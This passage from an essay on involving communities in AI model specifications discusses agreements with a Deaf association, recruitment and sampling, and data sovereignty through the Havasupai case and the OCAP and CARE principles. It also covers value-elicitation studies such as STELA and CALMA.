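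The agreement should also specify whom the delegates speak for in terms that people can check, such as "the members of this association" rather than "Deaf people." It should name the body that appoints delegates, explain how members can replace them, and list the groups that have no delegate.

The terms need the most detail on what is open to change. The partners could list the topic, the wording, the training examples, the weights and the tests, and note who decides each one and by what date. The developer should also list what is closed, such as its rules on biological weapons or the model's release date, so that the association can decide in advance whether to take part.

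Disputes are easier to plan for before anyone has a position to defend, and much depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the developer's draft takes effect, the developer can hold out, and a mediator will have little leverage. If the specification leaves the disputed issue out instead, the model falls back on whatever it learned from its other training, which may be worse for the association than either draft. A fairer default might be to adopt the parts both sides accept, publish both versions of the rest, and set a date for another attempt. A deadlock would then put some pressure on the developer, because readers could see what it had refused.

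### How AI projects find participants

Most AI projects never get as far as agreeing terms, because researchers first have to find a partner. To study how researchers do this, Kim and colleagues coded projects for who took part, who recruited them and how, stopping at 37 when new projects no longer produced new categories. They then contacted ten AI researchers they knew and interviewed five. Four were academics trained in computer science and one worked at a nonprofit.

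Projects tended to recruit either the people who would use the system or those who would create its data. Researchers usually made the first contact, most often through an organisation such as an advocacy group. Some projects deliberately left people out. One project building a tool for healthcare workers, for example, did not involve patients, whose relationship to the tool was less direct. Many papers gave too little detail to show how recruitment worked.

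All five interviewees relied heavily on personal networks. One described a colleague who emailed dozens of local nonprofits and gained no partners. Another still made cold calls, because using only existing contacts meant "talking to the same people with the same interests". A third had left out one affected group because ethics approval and other obstacles could have added years to the study. That researcher regretted the decision and thought even a small, biased sample would have been better than none.

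Three of the five interviewees said tools they had built for nonprofits were no longer in use after the handover. In one case, the partnership broke down just before launch, although the nonprofit's chief executive had been enthusiastic at the start. The interviewee thought the two sides should have collaborated explicitly from the beginning, with the nonprofit also attending the technical meetings.

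Researchers rarely publish their failed approaches to communities, so the published record mainly covers communities that said yes. A community that doesn't reply may be busy, or it may distrust the institution asking. Kim and colleagues recommend that researchers document refusals and build relationships before they need participants. They interviewed no community partners, so their study can't show how these approaches felt to the people being approached. Still, the personal networks of a developer's staff are unlikely to include many Deaf signers.

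### Random samples and affected groups

One answer to the problem of networks is to choose people by lot. In a representative sample, everyone in the population has roughly the same chance of a place, and nobody gets in by being loud or well connected. The developer can't easily favour friendly voices, and no leader can claim to speak for people who never chose a leader. A random sample of 1,000 also has a known margin of error of about three percentage points either way, but nobody can calculate how much an association's vote differs from the views of deaf people who never joined. Bondre warns that participatory projects often end up with educated, tech-savvy people who are easy to reach, while claiming to represent a wider community.

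Bondre's remedy, however, is to seek out marginalised people deliberately, and the case for this is also strong. A parent's question about cochlear implants matters far more to a deaf child than to most of the public. A national sample also includes very few affected people, who may spot harms that others miss.

Survey researchers can correct the small numbers by oversampling, or recruiting more members of a small group than its share of the population would supply. Suppose the developer surveys 900 members of the public and 100 Deaf signers. If it chose the signers at random, it can estimate their views to within about ten percentage points. But if it weights the answers to match the population, the 100 signers together count for about as much as one person. If it leaves the answers unweighted, people no longer have an equal voice, and the signers can still be outvoted nine to one.

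Oversampling also requires a list of people to sample from, and no register covers everyone who signs. Elmqvist and colleagues cite Young and colleagues' distinction between "calculable" publics, which suit commercial AI, and publics that identify themselves. Deaf signers largely belong to the second group.

Which method is more appropriate depends on whom the rule affects. Whether a chatbot should volunteer opinions on elections affects nearly everyone, so a representative sample should carry more weight there than any association. Whether "hearing impaired" is insulting mostly concerns the people it describes. Cases in between are harder, such as whether the chatbot should mention signing to every parent who asks about implants. There the developer could negotiate with the association and also survey deaf adults outside it and parents of deaf children, reaching both groups through schools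 and clinics. If most of those deaf adults rejected the delegates' position, the delegates would have to explain why it should still prevail.

### Dissent, capture and fatigue

Members of a community may disagree with one another even when they negotiate as a group. Israel and colleagues note disputes over who represents a community, whom its organisations exclude, and which organisations get to take part. In the constructed case, the delegates might include a signer who loves her implant and a man who thinks surgeons should never operate on infants. The agreement could reserve seats for people who use implants and let any group of delegates attach a dissenting statement.

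Sometimes the text can include both sides of a disagreement. A principle might require the chatbot to tell parents that deaf people disagree about implants and to give the main reasons on each side. Both delegates could probably accept that. This won't work for every choice, because the chatbot needs a default word for deafness. The delegates would have to vote on that word and record the size of the minority.

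Capture is harder to detect, because a community's leaders may present their own interests as everyone's. Zhao and colleagues describe one advisory board whose members were all chosen by chiefs or health workers. At South African vaccine trial sites, an ad hoc meeting elected one person to represent 50 families, and violence against women limited some women's participation in another board. Even well-chosen members sometimes hesitated to contradict doctors, whom they had learned not to question.

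Elections are the obvious remedy, but few of the boards held them. At one that did, competing work kept turnout low. The association could elect some delegates and draw others by lot from its members, which would keep its leaders from filling every seat. Fixed terms and published minutes would also help. Delegates also need training, since those who don't understand how a reward model works may defer to engineers, much as board members deferred to doctors. Zhao and colleagues found that researchers often handled training badly.

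Fatigue makes capture more likely, because the people who keep coming to meetings tend to have time to spare or something to gain. Thirteen of the publications that Zhao and colleagues reviewed reported that jobs and other obligations kept members away, and some boards had to advise several studies at once. One of Kim's interviewees said researchers should check whether a community organisation has the capacity to take part before inviting it.

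A developer can reduce the burden by first reading what the association has published, so that its members don't have to explain Deaf culture from scratch again. Several developers could also share one round of meetings instead of each holding its own. This would save the association many evenings, but the same few delegates would then influence most of the chatbots that parents use, so a bad choice of delegates would do more damage.

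## Who controls the record of what people say

If several developers shared one round of meetings with the Deaf association, they would also share the record of what people said. It might include recordings, transcripts, votes, rankings of possible answers, and draft rules. A transcript might contain a member's account of a childhood operation. A table of votes contains no names, but it shows what Deaf signers will tolerate. A draft rule contains almost no personal information, and the developer probably means to publish it. Anyone who keeps this material can use it again, perhaps to train a later model or to claim the association's support for something it never discussed.

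### What research consent covers

The Common Rule is the main US regulation for research on people, and it covers studies that federal agencies conduct or fund. Researchers ask each participant for consent, and an ethics committee called an institutional review board checks the plan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the consent form must state whether researchers may remove identifying details from people's material and then reuse it without asking again. Where relevant, it must also state that someone may profit from the material. Under the 2018 version of the rule, researchers can ask at the outset for "broad consent" to later studies.

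The researchers usually keep the record. Once they separate it from the participants' identities, the federal rules do not cover further research on it, as *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains. They can generally publish a transcript without names or pass it to another laboratory.

The Common Rule generally does not bind a developer that pays for its own workshop. The members' control over the record then depends on the form the developer writes and on privacy law. European data protection law, for example, lets a person demand a copy of her personal data and often its deletion. It does not cover anonymous data, and it gives an association no such rights over what its members said as a group.

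### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin to look into an apparent diabetes epidemic. Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University who had worked with the Havasupai since 1963, brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow. The fullest account of what followed is in the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008). The judges took most of it from an independent investigator's report and, as the law required at that stage of the case, read the facts in the tribe's favour.

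Markow also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her the Havasupai probably would not be interested, though he did not rule it out. She almost immediately applied for a grant to study it in the tribe, and got it. In May 1990 the tribal council authorised research into a genetic link with diabetes, according to *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*. By the court's count, the researchers then took blood from more than 200 people over two years, and the university let 15 tribe members attend some summer courses for free.

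The consent form was much broader than what the council had authorised. *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* reports that it allowed researchers to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", while the donors believed they were giving blood only for diabetes research. The article says there were about 400 donors and that all of them signed. Other accounts give lower numbers and disagree about who signed what.

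In November 1991 Markow reported that the Havasupai varied too little genetically for genes to explain who got diabetes. Researchers at Arizona State and elsewhere kept using the blood. It supplied data for at least four doctoral dissertations and a number of papers, some of them on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migrations from Asia to North America. The migration research conflicted with the Havasupai's belief that their people originated in the Grand Canyon.

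Martin learned of this research in 2002. In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended a dissertation defence and asked the student how the researchers had obtained the donors' permission. The court called the answer "equivocal at best". In May the tribe banished the university's professors and employees from its reservation. It then agreed to a joint investigation, which produced a 152-page report.

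The tribe offered to settle for $50 million and then sued, as did 52 of its members in a separate case. A federal court dismissed several claims, including those the tribe had brought on its members' behalf. A state court dismissed the remaining claims because the claimants had not given facts in their letters to support the sums they asked for. In 2008 the appeals court reversed that decision two to one, which let the cases go ahead, but it did not rule on consent.

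The lawsuits never reached trial. Mello and Wolf (2010) reported in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* that on 20 April 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe. It also returned the remaining blood samples, and the settlement included scholarships and help in seeking money for a clinic and a high school. Markow maintained that she had permission for her work. Mello and Wolf concluded that the settlement left open what counts as adequate consent to store samples and use them later.

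### Why individual consent was not enough

A better consent form would have helped, but Stanford Law School's *DNA Returned To Tribe, Raising Questions About Consent* concludes that forms alone may not ensure that people understand how researchers may use their samples. Even if every donor had read and signed a form that mentioned migration research, the findings would still have described all Havasupai, including children and adults who gave no blood. The 200 donors had no authority, individually or together, to consent for the tribe.

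Removing the donors' names would not have solved this either, because the claim about migration concerned the Havasupai as a people. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* warns that stigma and other group harms can arise when a sample keeps its group label. Votes from a Deaf panel carry the same risk, because a developer could delete every name and still publish the finding that most Deaf signers would tolerate a particular insult.

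Review boards are poorly placed to catch such harms. Under US federal regulations, published on eCFR, a board should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. Those are the main effects of work on a model specification, which is meant to change what a chatbot tells millions of people. *The protection of non-subjects from research harm*, by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, recommends that boards also try to minimise risks to people who are not research subjects. This would help, but the board would still be judging the risk on the community's behalf.

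Researchers can also avoid a community's institutions by recruiting its members one at a time. *A contextual integrity approach to genomic information* cites Tsosie and colleagues' complaint that researchers recruit Indigenous people in cities with only their individual consent, without consulting their tribes. A developer could do something similar through a survey company. Fifty Deaf people might each click "agree", as they are entitled to, but together they would tell the developer a good deal about a group that never discussed the project.

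The Havasupai council, however, had approved the original study on the tribe's behalf. But the tribe had no control over the samples once they left the canyon, and the people who held them could advance their careers by using them. Community leaders therefore need some control over later uses, as well as the right to give or refuse permission at the start.

Group control also has drawbacks. *Our Theater of Anonymity* notes that many people in communities affected by rare and genetic diseases want their data shared more openly because they need the research. In interviews reported in *Genetic research with Indigenous Peoples* (Garrison and Carroll, 2023), one tribal leader wanted new consent for every new study, while another feared that leaders who controlled the flow of information could hurt their own people. Garrison and Carroll recruited 42 people who were already engaged in public discussion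 or scholarship on genetic research, and most had postgraduate degrees, so the interviews cannot show how common either view is.

### OCAP and CARE

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their people, lands and knowledge. It is part of the right to self-determination, which the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognised in 2007. Data sovereignty means that a people decides through its own institutions who may collect, keep and reuse such data, and that an individual's consent does not replace that decision.

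Garrison and Carroll note that some tribal laws make all data from a study the property of the tribe and require researchers to return it when the study ends. The National Institutes of Health normally require the researchers they fund to deposit genomic data in federal databases, but allow an exception where tribal law forbids it. Some researchers have nonetheless complained that journal editors asked them to deposit data they had agreed with a tribe not to share.

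The best-known set of rules is OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. First Nations representatives overseeing a national health survey in Canada set out the first version in 1998, and the First Nations Information Governance Centre now holds the trademark. Suppose a First Nation tells certain stories only in winter, as several North American peoples do, and its elders meet a developer to discuss what a chatbot should do when someone asks for one of these stories in July. OCAP would apply to their meeting roughly as follows.

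| Principle | What it means | In the elders' meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The nation owns information about itself collectively, as a person owns personal information | The recordings and votes belong to the nation |
| Control | The nation governs each stage, from the questions to later uses | The developer needs the nation's agreement before it trains a model on the transcript |
| Access | The nation can see data about itself wherever others hold it, and decides who else may | The developer hands over its notes and test results |
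| Possession | The nation physically holds the data | The recordings stay on the nation's own server |

Possession is the most practical of the four OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession), because a people that holds its data can stop others from using it without winning a lawsuit. The Havasupai, who did not hold their blood samples, spent years trying to find out where they had gone. But possession also requires servers, security and staff, which a small nation may not be able to afford.

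OCAP influenced CARE, a later, shorter and more general set of principles for Indigenous peoples everywhere. UMass' *Indigenous Data Governance* records that participants drafted CARE at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2018, and that the Global Indigenous Data Alliance (GIDA), a network formed the following year, adopted it. *Collective benefit* means that Indigenous peoples should be able to gain from data about them. *Authority to control* means that institutions should recognise a people's rights over such data and help the people exercise those rights. *Responsibility* means that those who use the data must show how they support the people's self-determination. *Ethics* means that the people's rights and well-being should be the main concern from collection to any future use.

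CARE was a response to FAIR, a set of rules for scientific data published in 2016. FAIR data are findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. In practice, they have a catalogue entry, a standard format and clear terms of use. A transcript of the elders' meeting could meet all four conditions even if the elders had not agreed to its release. The Australian Research Data Commons' *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2025) describes this as a "clear deficit" in FAIR. The two sets are still compatible because FAIR does not require data to be open to everyone. A public catalogue could list the elders' transcript and direct would-be readers to the nation.

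Universities and governments adopted CARE quickly, but some of its supporters came to worry about how these institutions used it. In *Aligning policy and practice to implement CARE with FAIR*, Taitingfong, Martinez and colleagues (2024) argued that CARE was originally meant to direct researchers to each community's own protocols. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance made this its official position in *CARE Directs Us Home*, published in July 2025. Under this position, a people's own standards come before CARE, and a people without standards can use CARE as a guide to writing them. CARE is a minimum in every case, including for data collected in the past.

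This makes things harder for a developer, which would probably prefer to apply one policy everywhere. A developer that said it followed CARE but never asked the First Nation about the Nation's own rules would not be following CARE. Local rules can also leave questions open. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities* reviewed 38 guidelines on consent and found that some were vague about reuse and suggested broad consent for "future research", much like the form that failed the Havasupai.

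### Labels that travel with a record

A community that does not hold its own data can still attach conditions to it. Local Contexts, an organisation founded in 2010, provides digital labels that communities can use to request credit, mark material as not for commercial use, or explain that people should hear or see it only in a certain season. The community writes the label's text, and an archive displays it in the catalogue entry, where anyone who finds the record can see it. If a community hasn't yet written labels, the archive can post a notice acknowledging that the community has an interest in the material.

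The Library of Congress, for example, holds songs and stories that an anthropologist recorded on wax cylinders from Passamaquoddy people in Maine in 1890. Its online catalogue now carries the Passamaquoddy Tribe's labels, including one whose Passamaquoddy name means that the recording is not sold. The First Nation could similarly put a seasonal label on the recording of its elders.

Ignoring a label carries no penalty of its own, so labels depend on people reading the catalogue and wanting to do the right thing. Software that gathers text for AI training may copy the transcript without the label. Even if it copied both, the trained model would not reliably connect the elders' words with the conditions attached to them, and a user who asked for the story in July might get it. To enforce its terms, the nation needs a contract or a licence, such as the Kaitiakitanga licence used for Māori data,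 and preferably possession of the record as well.

### Are values a kind of data?

OCAP and CARE developed around health surveys, samples and research data. A developer that consults the elders mainly wants norms for what its model should say and what it should leave alone, and principles for governing data may not cover those norms. In an opinion piece summarised in United Nations University's *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples* (2026), Miole and Park call for Indigenous authority over data, languages, knowledge and cultural materials in AI systems, but they do not list values.

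The argument for including norms is that they contain a community's knowledge. When elders spend several evenings deciding what outsiders may hear, they draw on ceremonies, family histories and old disputes, and some of that knowledge ends up in the rule they agree on. Even a one-line rule about winter stories reveals that the stories exist and that the nation restricts them. The nation's members worked out the rule together, and the developer may earn money from it. In IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence*, Peter-Lucas Jones of the Māori media organisation Te Hiku compares data to land and warns that peoples without control of their data will be "landless in the digital world". Someone who thinks of values the same way will see collecting norms without permission as a repeat of the taking of land.

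The comparison with land is limited, because the elders still have their norm after a developer adopts it. People also usually state norms because they want others to follow them. The Deaf association, for example, wants every chatbot to present signed languages as full languages. If the association owned that norm, a developer would need its permission to describe signing respectfully, and could cite the lack of a licence to excuse a disrespectful answer. Two communities may also hold the same norm, and it is hard to see how either could own it exclusively. Ownership would be dangerous inside a community too, since leaders could use it to stop a member from stating her own moral views in public.

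The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) gives some support to both sides. It describes Indigenous data as "grounded in community values, which extend to society at large". This ties the data closely to the values but also suggests that the values themselves are meant to reach beyond the community.

The objection that nobody can own a norm seems right, but a community can still have a claim over the recordings, the votes and whatever its members disclosed while explaining the norm. Similarly, someone can believe that nobody owns the facts about ancient migration and still think that the researchers wronged the Havasupai by using blood given for a different purpose. The community also has a claim over its name. Any developer may decide to present signing as a reasonable choice, but only the association can say that it approved the wording.

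The winter stories are a harder case because the norm can hardly be separated from the knowledge. The nation might be content for a chatbot to follow its rule but not want the rule published, and it has good grounds for refusing publication. If the developer cannot accept a rule that it may not publish, the developer should say so before the elders explain anything.

### Groups that are not Indigenous peoples

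The Deaf association might want to adopt OCAP or CARE for its own meetings. GIDA's 2025 statement cites similar proposals for genetic research on Roma people in Europe and for data about vulnerable communities in wartime. Such proposals are understandable because findings about Roma as a group can hurt Roma who never took part in the research, whether or not anyone calls them Indigenous.

But Indigenous data sovereignty is also a claim about who has authority. A tribe in the United States is a government, and its council can pass laws that bind researchers on its land. The Fort Peck tribes in Montana regulate how researchers share data. *Planning for implementation and sustainability of a community-based suicide surveillance system* describes a study that had to follow their law, which calls for community consent as well as individual consent. The Deaf association has members, a constitution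 and perhaps a lawyer, but it cannot pass laws, and most deaf people may never have joined it.

Applying the CARE principles loosely could also harm the Indigenous peoples who wrote them. If a developer treated CARE as a courtesy owed to any group it consulted, a tribal government would have about the same standing as a patients' charity. In its statement, GIDA doesn't oppose wider use, but it restates that CARE's original purpose was to uphold Indigenous peoples' rights and interests.

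The association can borrow the practice. One participant in *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* remarked that Americans readily accept the collective rights of corporations but feel uneasy about those of tribes. The association can benefit from this acceptance of corporate rights, because in most countries it can hold property and sign contracts as a company does. Its agreement with the developer could let the association keep the recordings, require its approval for any reuse, and allow it to check any publication that uses its name. Those terms would bind the developer but not a rival that surveyed Deaf people separately. They should not stop any member from telling her own story elsewhere. The association would do well to credit the Indigenous work it learned from and to avoid calling its contract sovereignty.

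### Open datasets and data commons

Developers sometimes publish what the public told them. OpenAI, for example, has released rankings and written reasons from a 2025 survey of about a thousand people. Publishing the answers lets outsiders check whether the developer summarised them fairly, and lets other developers reuse them instead of asking the same people again. Open release with proper consent is probably the right default for surveys that ask the general public general questions.

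Members of small groups face a greater risk of being identified. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 people includes five Deaf signers and lists each person's sex, one of five age bands and one of ten regions. If all 100 combinations are equally likely, a given signer has about a 96 per cent chance of being the only one of the five with her combination. A colleague who knew she had taken part could probably find her answers, including anything she wrote about her parents.

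An open dataset could also make it easier for developers to stop asking the community. With enough published rankings from Deaf signers, any developer could train a model to stand in for them and report that it had "consulted" them. Some teams in Delgado and colleagues' study trained models as stand-ins for their participants. Nobody could take the rankings back, because people would already have downloaded copies.

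The developer could instead publish the totals and the reasons for its decisions and leave the transcripts with the community. A data commons goes further by putting the records under shared governance. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), UNESCO published conclusions about data commons on 21 October 2026, from a meeting it convened in New York with Microsoft and The GovLab, a governance research centre. In the kind of commons discussed there, communities set the conditions for accessing and using their linguistic and cultural data. The conclusions call for Indigenous peoples to make decisions from the earliest stages of designing a system, rather than merely appear in the data.

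So far these are non-binding proposals, accompanied by a small programme that gives five or six Indigenous-led initiatives six months of online training and mentoring. AIthropology Lab also notes that Microsoft took part alongside the communities that should be setting the terms. Speakers at a GovLab webinar likewise warned that a single model of governance can become a way of applying pressure from above, according to *Navigating Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a report on the webinar by Verhulst, Harris and colleagues.

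In a commons for elicitation, several Deaf associations might put their transcripts in one archive and elect a board to run it. The board could let a developer test its model's answers against the transcripts on the archive's computers, without copying anything. It could let a second developer use the same transcripts and refuse a third that wants to train a stand-in. Someone has to pay for the archive, however, and if the developers pay, the board may find it harder to refuse them.

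### Specifications in the public domain

Even if a transcript is well guarded, the developer will want to publish the rule that comes from it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both dedicated specifications to the public domain under CC0, a Creative Commons tool for permanently giving up copyright. Anyone may copy such a text, change it, sell it or train a model on it without asking. A developer can give up only its own rights, so CC0 doesn't cancel a contract with the association or anyone's right to privacy. But copyright doesn't protect ideas, and a one-sentence rule may have little or no protection, so once the rule is published, the association can no longer attach conditions to it.

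The association would probably welcome this, because it wants other developers to copy its sentence about signed languages, and a fee or licence would slow them down. It might still ask the developer to leave the association's name out of the text, since a later editor could reverse the sentence's meaning and leave the credit in place.

The First Nation has more to lose. It could offer a general rule for the public specification, such as that a model should tell users when a people restricts the telling of a story and refer them to that people. It could give the developer the list of stories and the reasons for the restrictions under a contract that allows their use only for training and testing the model on this rule. Readers could not then check the whole rule, which weakens one of the main reasons for publishing specifications. A reviewer whom both sides trust could inspect the list and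 report whether the model follows it, so the elders would not have to publish their stories to protect them.

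## Drawing out values through discussion

Once the developer and the Deaf association have settled their terms and decided who keeps the recordings, they still have to find out what members want a chatbot to say. Asking members for principles tends to produce answers that nobody would dispute. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, ran into this problem when it helped several communities write constitutions for a chatbot. According to CIP's *Community Models*, people easily agree on ideas like "be fair" but find it much harder to say how a model that followed them would behave.

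Members' own experience produced more useful input. One community, made up of people returning to society after long prison terms, wanted the chatbot to recommend talking to a lawyer before a parole officer, partly because therapists who work for parole departments can pass on what their clients say. CIP thinks outside experts would probably not have identified this need, and suggests future groups start from specific cases where existing models fail.

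### The four stages of STELA

Google DeepMind had already built a study around specific cases. For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) ran eight focus groups, or small guided discussions, in the United States between December 2022 and March 2023. Of the 44 participants, 12 took part as women, 12 as Southeast Asians, 11 as African Americans and nine as Latinos.

The first stage produced dialogues for participants to discuss. Four outside experts, including journalists, academics and civil rights lawyers, listed kinds of toxic speech that each group encounters. The researchers turned these themes into prompts and had a language model play both a chatbot and a user trying to provoke it. They chose six to ten dialogues for each session from hundreds of samples per theme. They looked for borderline cases because a plainly harmless answer would have given people little to discuss.

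In the second stage, participants spent about half an hour on a survey that introduced chatbots and asked them to rate the dialogues on a seven-point scale. They then met by video for 90 minutes in groups of four to six people from the same demographic. A professional moderator asked for their reasons, and participants rated each dialogue again after discussing it.

In one dialogue, a user from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate at Berkeley. The chatbot says the user would probably qualify. When the user mentions five years of work as a software engineer, the chatbot replies, "you're no longer considered underprivileged". One participant said the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't tell and referred the user to someone who could. Participants also worried that such an answer might discourage people from pursuing higher education.

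The researchers turned remarks like these into rules in the third stage. When a participant said that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote a rule that the chatbot "should not be rude or judgemental towards the user". They then merged similar rules. The women's, Latino and Southeast Asian sessions had each led to a rule against assuming what users prefer. The merged rule tells the chatbot not to assume anything about a user's identity, preferences or intentions unless the user has stated it. The final list had 38 rules.

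Finally, four experts compared the rules with what participants had said. A second review checked them against safety practice, law and human rights, but its suggestions did not change the published list. Participants took part in neither review. If a Deaf woman objected to an answer that pitied her, this method might produce a rule against pitying any user, and nobody would ask her whether she was happy with that rule or whether her point was about signing.

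### Comparing the rules with developers' own

Bergman and colleagues compared their rules with three lists that developers had already written: 57 rules for Claude, 23 for Sparrow (a DeepMind research chatbot) and 11 for Llama 2 (a Meta model). They sorted all the rules into ten categories. A rule could belong to more than one category, so the percentages below are shares of the category labels assigned to each list, not of its rules.

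| Category | STELA (47 labels) | Claude (82) | Sparrow (24) | Llama 2 (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humble | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Honest | 10.6% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Rights-respecting | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

Bergman and colleagues conjecture that people who are often ignored or disbelieved may especially want even-handed answers. This is plausible, but the study's design could have produced much of the difference. The dialogues were about toxic speech towards particular groups, so it isn't surprising that people talked about bias. The researchers had also left out or softened the most toxic samples, which gave people less reason to ask for rules against abuse. And people discussing stereotypes were unlikely to bring up weapons, which Llama 2's rules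 cover.

The zero for Claude is also partly due to the categories. Claude's rules did mention freedom from discrimination, but the researchers classified that under human rights. For a fairer comparison, researchers could show the same dialogues to the developers' staff and turn their remarks into rules in the same way. Even then, they would learn little about current specifications, because Anthropic has since replaced its list.

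The more specific contributions are better evidence that the method works, because a developer could act on any of them without knowing what share of the rules concerned impartiality. Latino participants did not want the chatbot to call undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens". A participant in an African American session said an answer about unequal access to computers ignored the worse services that states provide to Black schools. Women criticised an answer about the wage gap for leaving out women who cannot have children or choose not to.

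### How much control participants had

Participants had some influence over the agenda. In each group's first session, the moderator asked what was missing from the dialogues, and the researchers used the answers to prepare the second session. But Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the process was not fully deliberative or participatory. Participants did not have to reach a shared position, and they did not use the chatbot themselves or propose rules.

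The participants also didn't represent organised communities. An outside company recruited them under broad demographic labels, and they had to speak fluent English, which many Latino and Southeast Asian immigrants don't. In the sessions they identified themselves by two letters, which protected their privacy but also meant that they had no association to ask later what had happened to the rules. In Arnstein's terms, STELA was a careful and paid consultation.

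Bergman and colleagues did not train a model on the 38 rules, and no one else appears to have published an account of doing so. They left open whether such rules would reduce harm more than developers' own. Members of CIP's communities wrote constitutions and voted on them through the online tool Polis. These constitutions did guide a chatbot as it drafted and revised each answer, though they did not change its training. Members then made little use of the chatbots, partly, CIP says, because anyone can already prompt an ordinary chatbot to suit themselves.

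### Letting a group choose what to measure

In STELA, researchers chose both the theme and the dialogues. *CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tried to leave more of these choices to participants. Developers typically judge models on dimensions such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but *CALMA* asks a group to name its own dimensions. It borrows from grounded theory, a social science method that builds categories from the material instead of starting with them.

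The pilot concerned a chatbot that would help high-school students with history. Eleven MIT students, all US citizens, and 15 professionals from India took part. After some training, participants talked to the chatbot about whatever they liked. They then labelled the values they noticed in their own conversations and in a few shared ones, and sorted the labels into clusters. Six of the MIT students and 12 of the Indian professionals later met in separate groups to agree on a final list.

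People interpreted the same text very differently. The MIT students' labels for one short answer about Thanksgiving ranged from "factual" and "dry" to "incomplete" and "racially biased". A tally of labels would not have shown how the MIT students differed from the Indian professionals. Both groups often used the word "bias", but the professionals emphasised religion and colonial rule, while the students emphasised race and cultural framing.

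The MIT students settled on six dimensions and the Indian professionals on 11. Both lists included naming sources, showing empathy and matching the difficulty of an answer to the reader. The Indian group also wanted the chatbot to catch false premises in a question, avoid telling students how to think, and let teachers choose between schools of historical thought.

We can learn little about Indians or Americans in general from these lists, because Soni and colleagues did not choose either group to represent a community, and both had too many men. The researchers suggest recruiting teachers and students in future. The Indian group was also twice as large and lost time to technical problems, so its longer list may partly reflect a shorter discussion of each item.

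Naming a dimension also doesn't settle where on it the model should stand. The Deaf association and a group of surgeons might both ask for "balanced" answers about implants but disagree about whether a particular answer was balanced. One CALMA participant found it hard to separate naming a dimension from taking a position on it, because taking a position made the value visible. CALMA therefore seems better suited to deciding what a developer should test than to writing the rule itself.

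### What ratings leave out

Ratings are much cheaper to collect than discussions. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, by Ali, Zhao and colleagues, trained models directly on ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, about 25 times as many as took part in STELA. Each person rated five chatbot responses for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness.

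People who rated the same response disagreed in 85.3 per cent of cases, although this figure counts a 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale as a disagreement. Agreement was also low within demographic groups. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, agreement about toxicity within each group ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 for women, men, liberals, conservatives, and Black and White raters. A group's average rating can therefore hide much disagreement among its members.

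Of the responses that people rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 20.8 per cent as toxic, and the ratings don't show why. Perhaps some of these responses comforted the user while insulting someone else, but a researcher would have to ask the raters to find out.

Discussion can bring out such reasons. One participant in the CALMA pilot had learned at school that Gutenberg invented the printing press, and found out later about earlier printing in China and Korea. The participant wanted the chatbot to mention this earlier printing, but thought an American student who asked about the first president should just be told it was George Washington. Someone who could only rank "accuracy" above "global context" could not have expressed this distinction.

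Discussion can also change people's minds. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) describes a project that collected individual judgements and then judgements from small groups that discussed the same material. In several cases, the discussion led people to reinterpret the criteria or revise their ratings. The project treats the remaining disagreement as a result and uses it to decide whether a criterion is clear enough to serve as a benchmark.

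People may change their minds in a discussion because they give in to a confident speaker, not because they are better informed. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports on exercises that put people into groups with similar views, then into mixed groups. In one comparison, 76 per cent of participants agreed that the decisions of similar groups reflected their preferences, compared with 55 per cent for mixed groups. In the mixed groups, decisions matched younger participants' preferences less closely than before and older participants' preferences more closely. The order of the rounds may explain some of this, but participants also reported that it was hard to make sure everyone took an equal part.

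The Deaf association could have younger members with implants and older members without them meet separately, then together. If everyone also rated the chatbot's answers privately before and after each meeting, as in STELA, the association could see whose ratings had changed and ask those members whether they had heard a good argument or had just grown tired of disagreeing.

### Preparing people without steering them

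A facilitator can influence a discussion without expressing an opinion. STELA's moderator kept people on topic, which is reasonable in a 90-minute meeting but can exclude questions like the Deaf member's question about hospital chatbots.

CALMA's researchers gave minimal guidance, but before the group discussions they sent each participant a word cloud of the group's most frequent labels. Participants then chose their own top three, and the word cloud may have swayed some of them towards popular labels. It would have been safer to show it afterwards.

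A sponsor's opening question can have a larger effect. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* summarises a deliberation with 503 people in the United States and India that Meta ran with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and several other companies. The organisers asked how people should use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) and where users see the most value in them. Participants were cautious about letting agents handle risky medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if they could give final approval. These answers are useful, but the guiding questions presupposed that people should use agents for something.

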